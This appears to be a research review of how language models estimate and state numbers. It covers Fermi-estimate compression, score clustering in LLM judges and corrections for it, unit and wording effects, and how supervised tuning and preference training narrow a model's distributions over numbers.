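Fermi questions ask for quantities that people can only estimate roughly, and the answers often span many powers of ten. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected about 350 answers per question from each of 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. All 15 overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the switch typically at about 2 million. They report how the error falls as the true value rises, with both on a log scale. Adding 1 to their figures gives the slope of stated values on true values, which ranges from 0.52 to 0.79.

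With a slope of 0.65, such a model would state about 14,000 when the true value is 1,000 and about 110 million when it is one billion. These distortions are large, but a linear trend in the true value explained only 17% of how the models' typical errors varied from question to question, and most errors were specific to the question.

Decoding does not explain the compression. Averaging 30 answers on the log scale approximates the mean of the distribution the model was sampling from, but it reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. The models answered at a temperature of 0.4, which narrows the distribution, but raising the temperature to 0.8 or 1.0 in four of them changed the error of the averaged estimates by at most about 1%.

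There is some evidence that much of the compression was appropriate. Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a linear correction on questions with known answers. It removed the models' general tendency to overestimate but didn't change how much their errors varied between questions. If the models had compressed far too much, stretching their estimates should have reduced that variation. On average, the models set the centre too high. In one set of questions, half of the true values were between about 60 and 40,000,000, so a crossing point of 2,000,000 is too high for most of them.

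### Experiments modelled on human psychophysics

Psychophysicists have long known that people's estimates of lengths, durations and other magnitudes drift towards the middle of the range. Ma and colleagues had nine models estimate the position of a mark on a line, the ratio of two lines, the straight-line distance between the ends of a path, and the length of a conversation from its transcript. The models saw their earlier trials, and in three of the tasks the material came as text, as an image or as both.

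Llama 4 Maverick's estimates of line ratios drifted towards the middle much as people's do. Ma and colleagues don't list slopes for the models, but they tested whether the models gave the prior more weight when they should. They blurred the images, lengthened the history of earlier trials, gave the usual range of values, or told the model that its data were noisy and that it should combine them with prior expectations. For each change, a model gained a point if the weight rose or stayed the same and lost one if it fell. Out of a maximum of 15 points over three tasks, GPT-5 Mini scored about 12, Llama 4 Maverick about 11, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite less than 1.

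Some models therefore compress more when the weighting rule requires it. But the score counts only the direction of the change, so a model that compressed ten times too much could get full marks. Models were also easily misled about the prior. Their errors generally increased when the prompt gave a deliberately wrong range of earlier values.

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, found extreme compression even where nothing about the magnitude was uncertain. They asked models how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50, and fitted the curve

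$$\text{rating} = \beta \times \text{amount}^{\rho}$$

The exponent $\rho$ is the slope on a log scale. It ranged from 0.01 to 0.37 across nine tuned models that rated each amount in a separate prompt. A £12 win is 60 times larger than a £0.20 win, but with an exponent of 0.2 its rating is only 2.3 times as high.

The exponent rose to between 0.87 and 0.98 when GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 rated all the amounts in one prompt. It rose less when the models rated the amounts one by one with their earlier ratings in view. A similar experiment with stock prices put the three setups in the same order. A likely reason for the low exponents is that a prompt with only one amount gives no indication of how much of the scale to leave for larger ones. The models can't be sensibly shrinking an uncertain amount, because the prompt states the amount. The experiment shows how strongly the ratings depend on what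 else is in the prompt. It doesn't show which set of ratings is better, because feelings about money have no true value to check against.

The base checkpoint of Llama 3.1 405B also had a very low exponent, about 0.07, so this compression can arise without post-training. Marks and Vollberg treat their base-model results as preliminary because those results come from one model in an earlier set of data.

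*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) tested Llama and Mistral models and found that the distances between hidden states for different magnitudes always fitted a logarithmic scale better than a linear one. On a logarithmic scale, 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200. Such a code can't produce the slopes in the Fermi questions without some further pull towards the centre, because it would not by itself pull a billion towards a million. Swapping the signals in the layers with the clearest logarithmic pattern also had no detectable effect on comparisons.

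### Judges that give almost everything an 8

Many language models that grade texts use only part of the scale. *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the base and tuned checkpoints of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models scored translations and grammatical corrections from 0 to 9, and the researchers averaged ten scores for each text. The tuned models' scores clustered around 8, even for sets of texts that people had scored very differently.

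Sato and colleagues measured the clustering with kurtosis, which is 0 for a normal curve and high when most values sit in a narrow peak and a few lie far away. For English–German translations, tuning raised kurtosis from 0.3 to 128 for Gemma and from 0.4 to 53 for Mistral, compared with 1.5 for the human scores. Gemma's correlation with the human scores fell from 0.33 to 0.08.

The effect was less general than these figures suggest. Kurtosis rose after tuning in all 12 comparisons on grammatical corrections but in only 15 of the 28 on translations, where it usually fell for Llama and Qwen. Sato and colleagues found less clustering on translations from Nepali and Sinhala, perhaps because these languages are rare in post-training data. Kurtosis also misses some forms of clustering. If a judge gives 97% of texts an 8 and the rest a 2, its scores have a kurtosis of 28, but if it gives half of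 them an 8 and half a 2, the kurtosis is −2, the lowest possible.

Despite clustering their scores, the tuned judges agreed with people more than the base checkpoints did in 24 of the 28 comparisons on translations. The four exceptions were all Gemma, on language pairs where its scores were heavily clustered. The base checkpoints' varied scores may have reflected poor understanding of the task more than finer judgement. Of the remedies Sato and colleagues tried on the tuned judges, changing the range of the scale worked better than raising the temperature or recalibrating the scores, but they had no rule for choosing the range.

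### Subtracting a judge's favourite numbers

If a judge prefers certain numbers whatever it is grading, that preference should also appear when it picks numbers at random. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, turn this idea into a correction:

1. Ask the judge for a random integer on the grading scale, in ten different wordings, and average the probabilities to get $P_{\text{rand}}(n)$.
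2. Have the judge grade a text and record its probability $P(n)$ for each score.
3. Lower the probability of scores that the judge also favours at random, then take the mean of the corrected distribution as the final score.

They make the correction by adding $\lambda\,[\log U - \log P_{\text{rand}}(n)]$ to the judge's raw score for each number, where $U$ is the same uniform probability for all of them. Since $U$ cancels out when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, this amounts to

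$$\tilde{P}(n) \propto \frac{P(n)}{P_{\text{rand}}(n)^{\lambda}}$$

For example, a judge might assign probabilities of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 to the scores 3, 4 and 5 when rating a text, and 0.20, 0.20 and 0.60 when choosing a score at random. With $\lambda = 1$, the corrected probabilities are 0.41, 0.41 and 0.18, and the mean score falls from 4.1 to about 3.8. Asato and colleagues chose $\lambda$ for each judge and task using a separate set of texts with human scores, so the method still needs some labelled data.

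They tested five judges with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In one version of the correction, the request for a random number stood alone, and in another it followed the instructions for the grading task. The table gives average rank correlations with human scores, multiplied by 100. The last column is an older method that measures the judge's preference by giving it an empty input such as "N/A":

| Task | No correction | Random number alone | Random number after task instructions | Empty input |
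|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of replies | 13.0 | 14.4 | 13.8 | 15.6 |
| Coherence of summaries | 34.4 | 35.0 | 38.0 | 36.8 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 61.9 | 65.0 | 71.5 | 68.1 |
| Relatedness of two sentences | 56.3 | 58.1 | 61.7 | 62.8 |

The largest average gain was 9.6 points, on sentence similarity, and it came mostly from Llama 3.1 8B, which improved from 7.5 to 47.0. The other four judges gained about 2 points on average. The empty input did better than random numbers on two of the four tasks, so the advantage of random numbers is modest.

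Most judges scored most replies 3 for helpfulness, although people gave 4 most often. When asked to pick at random, those judges seldom chose 3, so the correction made a score of 3 even more likely. The number a model picks most often at random can therefore differ from the score it gives most often. Adding the task instructions to the request also changed the random choices considerably.

Fujinuma's correction estimates the judge's bias toward certain labels using a smaller model from the same family, on the assumption that both share this bias. It subtracts a multiple of the smaller model's log-probabilities from the judge's. Over the four labellings, the average correlation rose from 0.392 to 0.438 for Qwen2.5-14B and from 0.344 to 0.375 for Llama 3.1 8B, although Llama's correlation fell slightly on the 0–4 and 3–7 scales, where it had been highest without the correction. The method may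 remove good judgement along with the bias, because the smaller model's probabilities also partly reflect coherence. When Fujinuma subtracted the log-probabilities of Qwen2.5-7B instead of the 3B model, the correlation on the 1–5 scale dropped from 0.470 to 0.282.

### Means instead of single scores

Taking the mean over score probabilities breaks ties between texts with the same most likely score, which helped the judges that Wang and colleagues tested. It doesn't remove a judge's preference for particular scores. If a judge adds probability to 5 for every text, its means will be too high and too close together.

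Two of the studies above used the same judges to grade the coherence of summaries from the same collection on a scale from 1 to 5. Fujinuma used single scores from greedy decoding and got correlations of 0.309 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.468 for Qwen2.5-14B. Asato and colleagues used uncorrected means over the score probabilities and got 0.136 and 0.464. The lower figure for Llama shows that such a mean does not guarantee a good ranking, but it does not show that averaging does harm, since the studies' prompts and test sets may have differed.

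## The same quantity in other units, words and answer formats

If a model puts the distance between two towns at 60 miles, it should put it at about 97 when the question asks for kilometres. Units allow a stricter test than rating scales, because the conversion between them is exact. For a distance, the test is whether the ratio

$$c = \frac{\text{stated kilometres}}{1.609 \times \text{stated miles}}$$

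equals 1.

Rounding alone can make a model fail this test. Sixty miles is 96.6 km, but a model that prefers round numbers will write 100, which makes the ratio 1.04. Both answers could come from a single estimate of 98 km, or 60.9 miles, with each figure rounded to the nearest ten. A researcher can allow for this by checking whether any single distance rounds to both answers, as every distance from 95 to about 104.6 km does for 60 miles and 100 km. If the answers are 60 miles and 120 km, rounding to the nearest ten can't have caused the mismatch, because 120 km stands for at least 115 km, or 71 miles, which would not round to 60.

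Comparing the means of the two answer distributions works better, because upward and downward rounding partly cancel. If the means agree after conversion but the written answers don't, rounding and decoding explain the difference. If the means also disagree, the model is probably giving a different estimate in each unit.

### Few direct tests of units

Few published experiments apply this test to estimates, and none seems to compare answers in thousands with answers in millions. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026) includes unit conversion as one of several ways to rewrite a quantity, but most of the other evidence comes from tests of accuracy or choice.

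The closest test is *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (2025), in which Bui, Park and colleagues asked seven open models about public finances, food prices and distances between cities. When the models could choose the unit, they gave distances between German cities in metric units, distances between American cities in imperial units, and financial figures in US dollars. They were most accurate when the question used the unit customary in that place, and much less accurate when, for instance, it asked for a food price per pound in a country that sells food by the kilogram.

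If each answer were an exact conversion of the other, accuracy would not depend on the unit, provided the scoring allowed the same percentage error in both. The fall in accuracy is therefore good evidence that the answers disagree, but it doesn't show why. Text about a metric country mostly gives prices per kilogram, so a model may have to recall that price and divide it by 2.2 to get the price per pound. Skipping the division would make the answer 2.2 times too high, while rounding would usually cause a much smaller error, so the sizes of the errors could help distinguish these causes.

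Currency made little difference in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026). Models chose between priced options in Hong Kong dollars and again in US dollars, at 0.13 US dollars to the Hong Kong dollar. The researchers then inferred from the choices how much each feature was worth. In a simple version of such a calculation, the appeal of an option is

$$U = \beta_{\text{view}} \times \text{view} - \beta_{\text{price}} \times \text{price}$$

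and the value of a view is $\beta_{\text{view}} / \beta_{\text{price}}$. If the choices stay the same, this value converts exactly from one currency to the other. The estimates in the two currencies were broadly in line. But the prompts listed every price, so the models never had to recall or state an amount, as they did for food prices.

Units can cause errors even when both quantities are in the prompt. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) had models compare pairs such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. Accuracy fell when the two quantities were close. A linear formula based on the difference between the numerals and the difference between the units predicted which quantity a model would choose. Changing the parts of the hidden states that track these differences also shifted the output. Sasaki and colleagues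 conclude that models weigh separate cues from the number and the unit, and that exact conversion to a common scale doesn't explain the answers on its own.

Such a method would fail mainly on close pairs. The logarithm of a length in metres is the logarithm of the numeral plus the logarithm of the unit's size in metres, so adding the two cues gives the right answer if they have equal weight. In base 10, 110 cm scores 2.04 − 2 = 0.04 and 1.2 m scores 0.08. If a model gives the unit only 90% of its proper weight, 110 cm scores 2.04 − 1.80 = 0.24 and wrongly ranks above 1.2 m, but it still ranks below 3 m, which scores 0.48.

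### Digit strings and digit counts

Changing the unit also changes the digits, and models don't treat numbers purely as magnitudes. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with two distances. One is the edit distance, the smallest number of digits to insert, delete or replace to turn one number into the other. The other depends on value:

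$$d(x, y) = 1 - e^{-|\ln x - \ln y|}$$

Here, the distance by value between two positive numbers is 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger. The numbers 785 and 685 differ in one digit and are 0.13 apart, while 785 and 791 differ in two digits but are less than 0.01 apart.

On average, value alone explained 61% of the variation in the ratings, edit distance alone 21%, and both together 73%. These percentages overlap because numbers close in value often share digits, so edit distance added about 12 points to what value explained. When the prompt marked the inputs as integers, edit distance alone still explained 16%.

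The resemblance between digit strings also affected decisions. In one task, models had to choose which of two test tubes, at 685 and 791 parts per million, was closer to a target of about 785. The correct answer is 791, but 685 shares more digits with the target. Llama 3.1 8B chose the wrong tube in 37% of such cases with three-digit numbers and 47% with five-digit ones. For GPT-4o, the error rates were 0.02% and 0.41%.

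These results suggest that if digit strings influence estimates, a model's answers should agree better between kilometres and metres than between kilometres and miles. Converting 1.5 km to 1,500 m keeps the leading digits, while converting it to 0.93 miles changes them. Marjieh and colleagues did not test this prediction. The effect may be small in stronger models, given GPT-4o's low error rates.

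A change of unit can also change how many digits a number has. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) put numbers into short sentences and measured the distances between their hidden states in six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. He compared two descriptions of these distances. One used only the difference between the numbers' logarithms, and the other added a fixed amount whenever a pair crossed from one digit to two, or from two to three.

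The second description fitted better at every layer in the main part of the analysis, for all six models. It raised the rank correlation by 0.02 to 0.09 at the boundary between 9 and 10, and by 0.16 to 0.48 at the boundary between 99 and 100. An invented boundary at 15 made the fit worse, and one at 150 improved it by at most 0.04. The base and tuned checkpoints of Llama 3 8B gave similar results, so this pattern doesn't depend on post-training. It doesn't depend on the number of tokens either, because Llama 3 writes both 9 and 10 as single tokens.

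The larger result at 100 may partly reflect the method. Cacioli added 1 to the distance at both boundaries, but the logarithms of the numbers span 1.6 in the first set (4 to 20) and 0.6 in the second (70 to 130), so the addition was larger relative to the range in the second set.

If the extra distance affected written answers, the same pair of lengths could seem further apart in one unit than in another. For example, 98 and 102 km lie on either side of 100, but in miles they are 60.9 and 63.4, both below 100. It is uncertain whether the extra distance has this effect. In the one model where Cacioli altered the hidden states along the direction that separates the two groups, doing so at an early layer strongly affected confidence in comparisons, but doing so in the middle layers hardly affected it.

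### Question wording and probability words

*More or Less Wrong* (2025) tested how wording affects answers to simple comparisons whose correct answer is "more", "less" or "equal". Comparative words in the prompt caused errors that tended to go in a consistent direction, even though the task required no outside knowledge.

In a single-author preprint from November 2026, Jhang measured a related effect by giving four models problems about two groups. For example, 60% of people might belong to a group with a 55% success rate and 40% to a group with a 25% success rate, which makes the overall rate 43%. A second version gave the failure rates, 45% and 75%, but still asked for the chance of success. When the models gave one direct estimate, their answers to the two versions differed by 9.2 percentage points on average. The difference disappeared when the prompt asked them to work through the arithmetic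 first.

A model can use words instead of numbers, as when it calls a 20% chance "unlikely". Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested whether 19 models could translate probabilities into words and back. They gave each model a number from 0 to 100 and asked for the word or short phrase that best described that probability. In a separate query, they asked the same model what number the phrase stood for. They drew 30 starting numbers and repeated both steps five times for each.

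The error is the gap between the first number and the last. Some loss is unavoidable, since several numbers share a phrase. A model that ends on only $k$ different numbers can't bring its average error below about $25/k$, even if it spaces them evenly and always picks the nearest. A model that ignores the question and always answers 50 has an expected error of 25. Some of the results were:

| Model | Different final numbers | Lowest possible error | Average error |
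|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
| Qwen-14B | 8 | 3.1 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 2.1 | 27.7 |

The last four models did no better than always answering 50, though they were not clearly worse either. With 30 random starting numbers, the average distance from 50 typically varies by about 2.6 points from one draw to another, so an error of 27 is compatible with that baseline. Using few different numbers was not the main problem, because GPT-5.4 ended on only nine and had one of the lowest errors.

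Petridis and colleagues also shuffled each model's final numbers among its starting numbers 5,000 times. For Mistral-7B, about 10% of the shuffles had an error as low as that of the real pairing, so its final numbers may have had no connection with the starting ones. Qwen-14B and GPT-5.4 nano did clearly better than their shuffles, and Llama 3 8B was borderline. A model's final numbers can partly follow the starting numbers and still have an error above 25, because a wrong answer of 10 or 90 usually produces a larger error than an answer of 50.

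GPT-5.4 nano had trouble mainly with converting words back into numbers. In a separate test, Petridis and colleagues asked it to explain its number for "impossible", and in at least one reply it reversed the scale and answered 90%.

### Word order and token probabilities

Wording also affects estimates taken from token probabilities. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2025) gave models sentences in which someone draws a marble from a bag of, say, 98 blue and 99 red ones. They measured the probabilities the models assigned to "blue" and "red" as the next word. The two should be almost equal, but GPT-4o gave "red" 99.7%.

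Their distance measure converts to percentage points for models that put nearly all their probability on the two colours. On this scale, GPT-4o was off by about 28 points on average over the marble problems. A rule that always gave 70% to the more common colour was off by about 11 points, and none of the 12 models did better.

A model that always picks the larger count may be making the best single guess, such as red when there are more red marbles, instead of reporting probabilities. This explanation is less plausible for the tuned models, because they were prompted to match the numbers. It also can't explain effects of word order, since naming blue before red doesn't change how many marbles there are.

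The order in which the prompt named the colours affected GPT-4o-mini's answers. When purple came first and white second, the model put most of its probability on purple for all 100 pairs of counts, including those with more white marbles. When white came first, it tended to favour whichever colour had the larger count. Other models showed different patterns. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, often picked the second colour.

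Averaging over both orders, which researchers often do to cancel order effects, would not be enough here. Suppose a model always picks purple when purple comes first and always picks the larger count when white comes first. Averaged over the two orders, it picks purple 100% of the time when there are more purple marbles and 50% of the time when there are fewer. A researcher who used these averages as implicit estimates would conclude that the model overstates the number of purple marbles, even if it read both counts correctly.

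### Smaller scales and weighted estimates

Jhang also varied the answer scale, using problems with a known probability. A typical problem gives a base rate and the reliability of a test. For example, if 10% of parts are faulty, and the test flags 90% of faulty parts and 10% of sound ones, a flagged part has a 50% chance of being faulty. Four models answered 16 such problems on scales from 0 to 100, 0 to 13 and 0 to 15, and Jhang converted the answers to percentages.

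Answers were less accurate on the smaller scales. When the problems gave percentages, the average error was 6.8 points higher on both small scales than on the 0–100 scale. When they gave counts, such as 90 out of 100, it was 8.2 points higher on the 0–13 scale and 11.5 points higher on the 0–15 scale. Rounding can't account for all of this, because even if every answer on the 0–13 scale had to be a whole number, rounding would move it by at most 3.8 percentage points.

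The smaller scales did reduce copying of numbers in their original form. When the problem contained percentages, 31% of answers on the 0–100 scale matched one of them, compared with 1% to 2% on the smaller scales. But a model can still copy a percentage after converting it, such as by writing 10.4 out of 13 for 80%. When Jhang compared the values after conversion, copying did not differ reliably between the scales.

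In an earlier exploratory run, Qwen3-8B was more accurate on small scales. Jhang planned the larger test before collecting its data, and in that test the four models were on average more accurate on larger scales. Dai and Wang's result in favour of a 0–20 scale for confidence ratings doesn't contradict this, because they measured how well ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, while Jhang measured the distance from a known probability.

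Another experiment replaced the single estimate with several. Four models, with equal weight in the averages, solved 12 probability problems of the type above and eight pairs of two-group problems. They gave one direct estimate, worked through the arithmetic first, listed several estimates, or listed several estimates with a weight for each. The table gives average errors, and the gap between the success and failure versions, in percentage points:

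| Measure | One estimate | Arithmetic first | Several estimates | Several weighted estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, base-rate problems | 5.05 | 0.76 | 7.75 | 10.51 |
| Error, two-group problems | 7.89 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 2.13 |
| Gap between success and failure versions | 9.22 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 4.04 |

Asking for a weighted list raised all three figures by 2 to 4 points over the same kind of list without weights. The weighted list did worse than a single estimate on the base-rate problems but better on the two-group problems. Working through the arithmetic did best on every measure, as one would expect for problems with an exact solution.

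A weighted list could do harm because the request changes the estimates a model writes, or because the weights spoil the average. To separate these effects, Jhang averaged the same lists again with equal weights. In an example from an earlier part of the study, a model gave estimates of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The weighted mean is 1.9% and the plain mean is 2.3%. Across the experiment, using the weights lowered the average errors and the gap by less than 0.1 point. The harm therefore came from the request, which led the models to write worse estimates.

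## How post-training changes a distribution over numbers

Post-training made the choice of a random integer less even in all 15 of Ansari's pairs of base and tuned models. In two model families, anchors shifted the tuned checkpoint's probabilities more than the base checkpoint's. Developers presumably don't intend to teach a model to favour a particular number, but the usual training objectives can have that effect, whether the model learns to imitate example replies or to maximise a reward.

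### One demonstrated answer per prompt

Supervised tuning raises the probability of example replies. For a demonstrated answer $a$, it minimises the loss $-\ln q(a)$, where $q(a)$ is the model's probability for that answer. Suppose a model gives each integer from 1 to 30 the same probability, and the tuning data contain a single request for a random integer, answered with 17. The loss starts at ln 30, or about 3.4, and reaches 0 only when 17 has a probability of 1. Each training step raises the raw score of 17 and lowers the scores of the other integers, though any of them would have been an equally good reply.

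With more replies to the same prompt, the best solution changes. If 40 of 100 examples reply 17, the average loss is lowest when the model gives 17 a probability of 0.40, so the objective rewards copying the frequencies in the data. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, argue that supervised tuning therefore has no built-in tendency to narrow a model's answers. They measure variety by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers match:

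$$C = \sum_n q(n)^2$$

The chance $C$ that two independently sampled answers match is 1/30 for a model that spreads its answers evenly over 30 integers and 1 for a model that always gives the same integer. Its inverse, $1/C$, is the number of equally likely answers that would give the same chance of a match.

Too few examples can narrow the answers even when the people who wrote them had no favourite. If they chose all 30 integers equally often and the data contain $k$ of their replies, a model that copies the frequencies exactly has an expected collision probability of

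$$\frac{1}{k} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)\frac{1}{30}$$

This is 1 for one reply, 0.13 for ten and 0.043 for a hundred, which correspond to 1, about 8 and about 23 equally likely answers. Averaged over many such datasets, the models would favour no integer, but each model trained on a single reply would always give that reply. Different models would also favour different integers, as Ansari found.

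Skobelev and colleagues tested how the amount of further training data affected four small instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models. Initially, three of the four repeated survey answers between 1.6 and 2.9 times as often as real respondents did. After enough training on the respondents' answers, the median ratio for all four was close to 1. When the training data were human solutions to programming problems, the ratios compared the average similarity of two programs. These ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved towards 1. Supervised tuning can therefore restore variety that earlier training removed, if the data contain it.

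### A reward and a penalty for moving away

Preference training and reinforcement learning raise the probability of replies that earn a high reward, such as a score based on human preferences. Many versions also penalise the model for moving away from a reference distribution $\pi_0$, which may come from the base checkpoint or from a supervised one. The objective is to find the distribution $\pi$ that maximises

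$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi_0$, which is 0 when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The optimum, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives it, is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

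where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, solve this equation for $r(y)$ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes $\beta \ln Z - \beta\, KL(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Only the second term depends on $\pi$, and it is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, aims at the same optimum but trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model.

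Suppose that 30 integers start with equal probability and that the reward for 17 is $\beta \ln 100$ higher than the reward for each of the others. The weight of 17 rises by a factor of 100 while the other 29 weights stay the same, so its probability goes from 0.033 to 100/129, or about 0.78. The probability of each of the others falls to 1/129, or 0.008. If the rewards stay fixed, halving $\beta$ squares the factor and gives 17 a probability of 0.997. Doubling $\beta$ reduces the factor to 10 and the probability to 0.26.

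A weak preference among raters can be enough to change the distribution. In the Bradley–Terry model, which preference training commonly uses, the chance that a rater prefers one reply to another is $1/(1 + e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the difference in reward. With $\beta$ at 0.1, $d$ in the example is 0.46, so raters would prefer 17 in 61% of comparisons.

This illustrates a mechanism but does not prove that it operated in any released model. The formula can reproduce any change between two distributions that give every answer some probability, because a reward of $\beta \ln(\pi / \pi_0)$ always fits. A good fit is therefore not evidence for the mechanism unless the actual rewards are known. For example, Gemma-3-4b's probability for 17 rose from 0.031 to 0.9996, which would require a reward advantage of about $11\beta$. Training may also stop before it reaches the optimum that the formula describes.

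The penalty limits the narrowing but can still leave one answer dominant. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that under such a penalty every answer in the reference distribution keeps a nonzero probability, and describes this as avoiding mode collapse, the loss of most of a model's variety. In the example, though, the model answers 17 more than three quarters of the time, even though all 30 integers keep some probability. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty counteracts but does not remove.

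If every valid integer earns the same reward and training penalizes divergence from the reference model, the optimal policy keeps that model's relative probabilities for those integers. Without the penalty, every distribution over them earns the same average reward, so the objective doesn't preserve an even spread.

### Raters who prefer typical answers

One possible source of unequal rewards is a preference for familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, model the reward as

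$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_0(y)$$

plus noise, where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real usefulness of a reply and $\alpha$ is the extra reward for text that a base model finds likely. To estimate $\alpha$, they took 6,874 pairs of replies from a public collection of human ratings. The replies in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same rating for correctness. Raters still tended to find the more predictable reply more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 when Llama 3.1 405B supplied the probabilities and 0.65 when GLM 4.5 did, both clearly above zero.

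Correctness is only one part of usefulness, so some of this preference may be for clearer writing. The ratings also concerned whole text replies, so raters' preference for likely wording does not show which integer they would favour.

If all answers are equally useful, putting this reward into the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

which has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of $1/\gamma$. Suppose the reference distribution gives 19 a probability of 0.045 and divides the rest equally among the other 29 integers. With $\gamma = 10$, the probability of 19 rises to 0.44. If all 30 start exactly equal, they stay equal for any $\gamma$, so a taste for typical answers can enlarge a small preference but can't create one.

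Typicality also cannot change how the integers rank by probability. The reference model's favourite should therefore remain the favourite, but only three of Ansari's 15 pairs kept the same one at N = 30. It is also hard to explain through typicality why multiples of 10 almost disappeared, since base checkpoints gave them roughly the share a uniform distribution would. Typicality could still have contributed if supervised tuning first created a new favourite and preference training then used that checkpoint as its reference.

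West and Potts also tested whether tuning only sharpens the base model's preferences. If tuning had only raised the base probabilities to a power, sampling at a higher temperature should restore the base distribution. They raised the temperature of the 8-billion-parameter tuned models in steps of 0.5 until the next-token distribution was at least as spread out as the base checkpoint's. The choice of integers was still less even than the base model's, and more of the probability went to invalid answers. This suggests that tuning did more than sharpen existing preferences, although the test is weaker because the base and tuned models received different prompts.

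Specific documents in the tuning data could explain why a model states certain numbers more often after post-training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced a recurring story pattern, with a character called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in the post-training data of one open model. Searching a model's tuning data for requests for random numbers could similarly show whether the integer it gives most often was common in the example answers.

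### Which stage narrows the answers

Kirk and colleagues reported in 2023 that reinforcement learning from human feedback produced less varied summaries than supervised tuning. The same study found no meaningful difference in variety for instruction following, as Skobelev and colleagues point out, so even the early evidence did not show a loss on every task.

For numbers, the best separation of stages comes from West and Potts, whose tuned models included three checkpoints from the Tulu 3 recipe. All three used the same chat format, so differences between them are easier to interpret than differences from the base checkpoint. When the models wrote single random integers, the supervised checkpoint was the closest to uniform of the tuned models. For sequences of ten integers, West and Potts give a chi-squared score, which is higher when the overall frequencies are less even:

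| Llama 3.1 checkpoint | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 13.9 | 29.2 |
| Tulu, supervised tuning | 52.3 | 21.8 |
| Tulu, DPO | 100.8 | 22.9 |
| Tulu, full recipe with reinforcement learning | 129.1 | 18.3 |
| Meta's own post-training | 115.1 | 43.6 |

In the smaller model, each post-training step made the number frequencies more uneven. In the larger model, frequencies were less uneven in all three Tulu checkpoints than in the base model, but the tuned models tend to avoid repeats, which evens out the frequencies without making the choices more random.

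Text shows that the effect of a stage depends on its data. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through three kinds of post-training. They drew 16 replies to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the replies differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base checkpoint's diversity:

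| Version | Supervised tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, trained to reason at length | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, trained to answer directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The examples for the Think version came from only two other models, while those for Instruct came from a wider range of sources. Instruct's supervised stage started from Think's supervised checkpoint and recovered a median of 40% of the diversity that checkpoint had lost. This agrees with Skobelev and colleagues' finding that varied examples can restore variety. Because Instruct was trained from a Think checkpoint, the two versions are not independent tests.

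*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes work by Liu that reached a different conclusion, that supervised tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. This disagreement is unsurprising given the Olmo results, where the same two methods had very different effects within one model family. Reinforcement learning alone isn't enough to cause the loss of diversity either, since RL-Zero kept most of the base model's diversity. The reinforcement learning in the Think and Instruct versions used no KL penalty, so the formula for the optimum doesn't apply to it.

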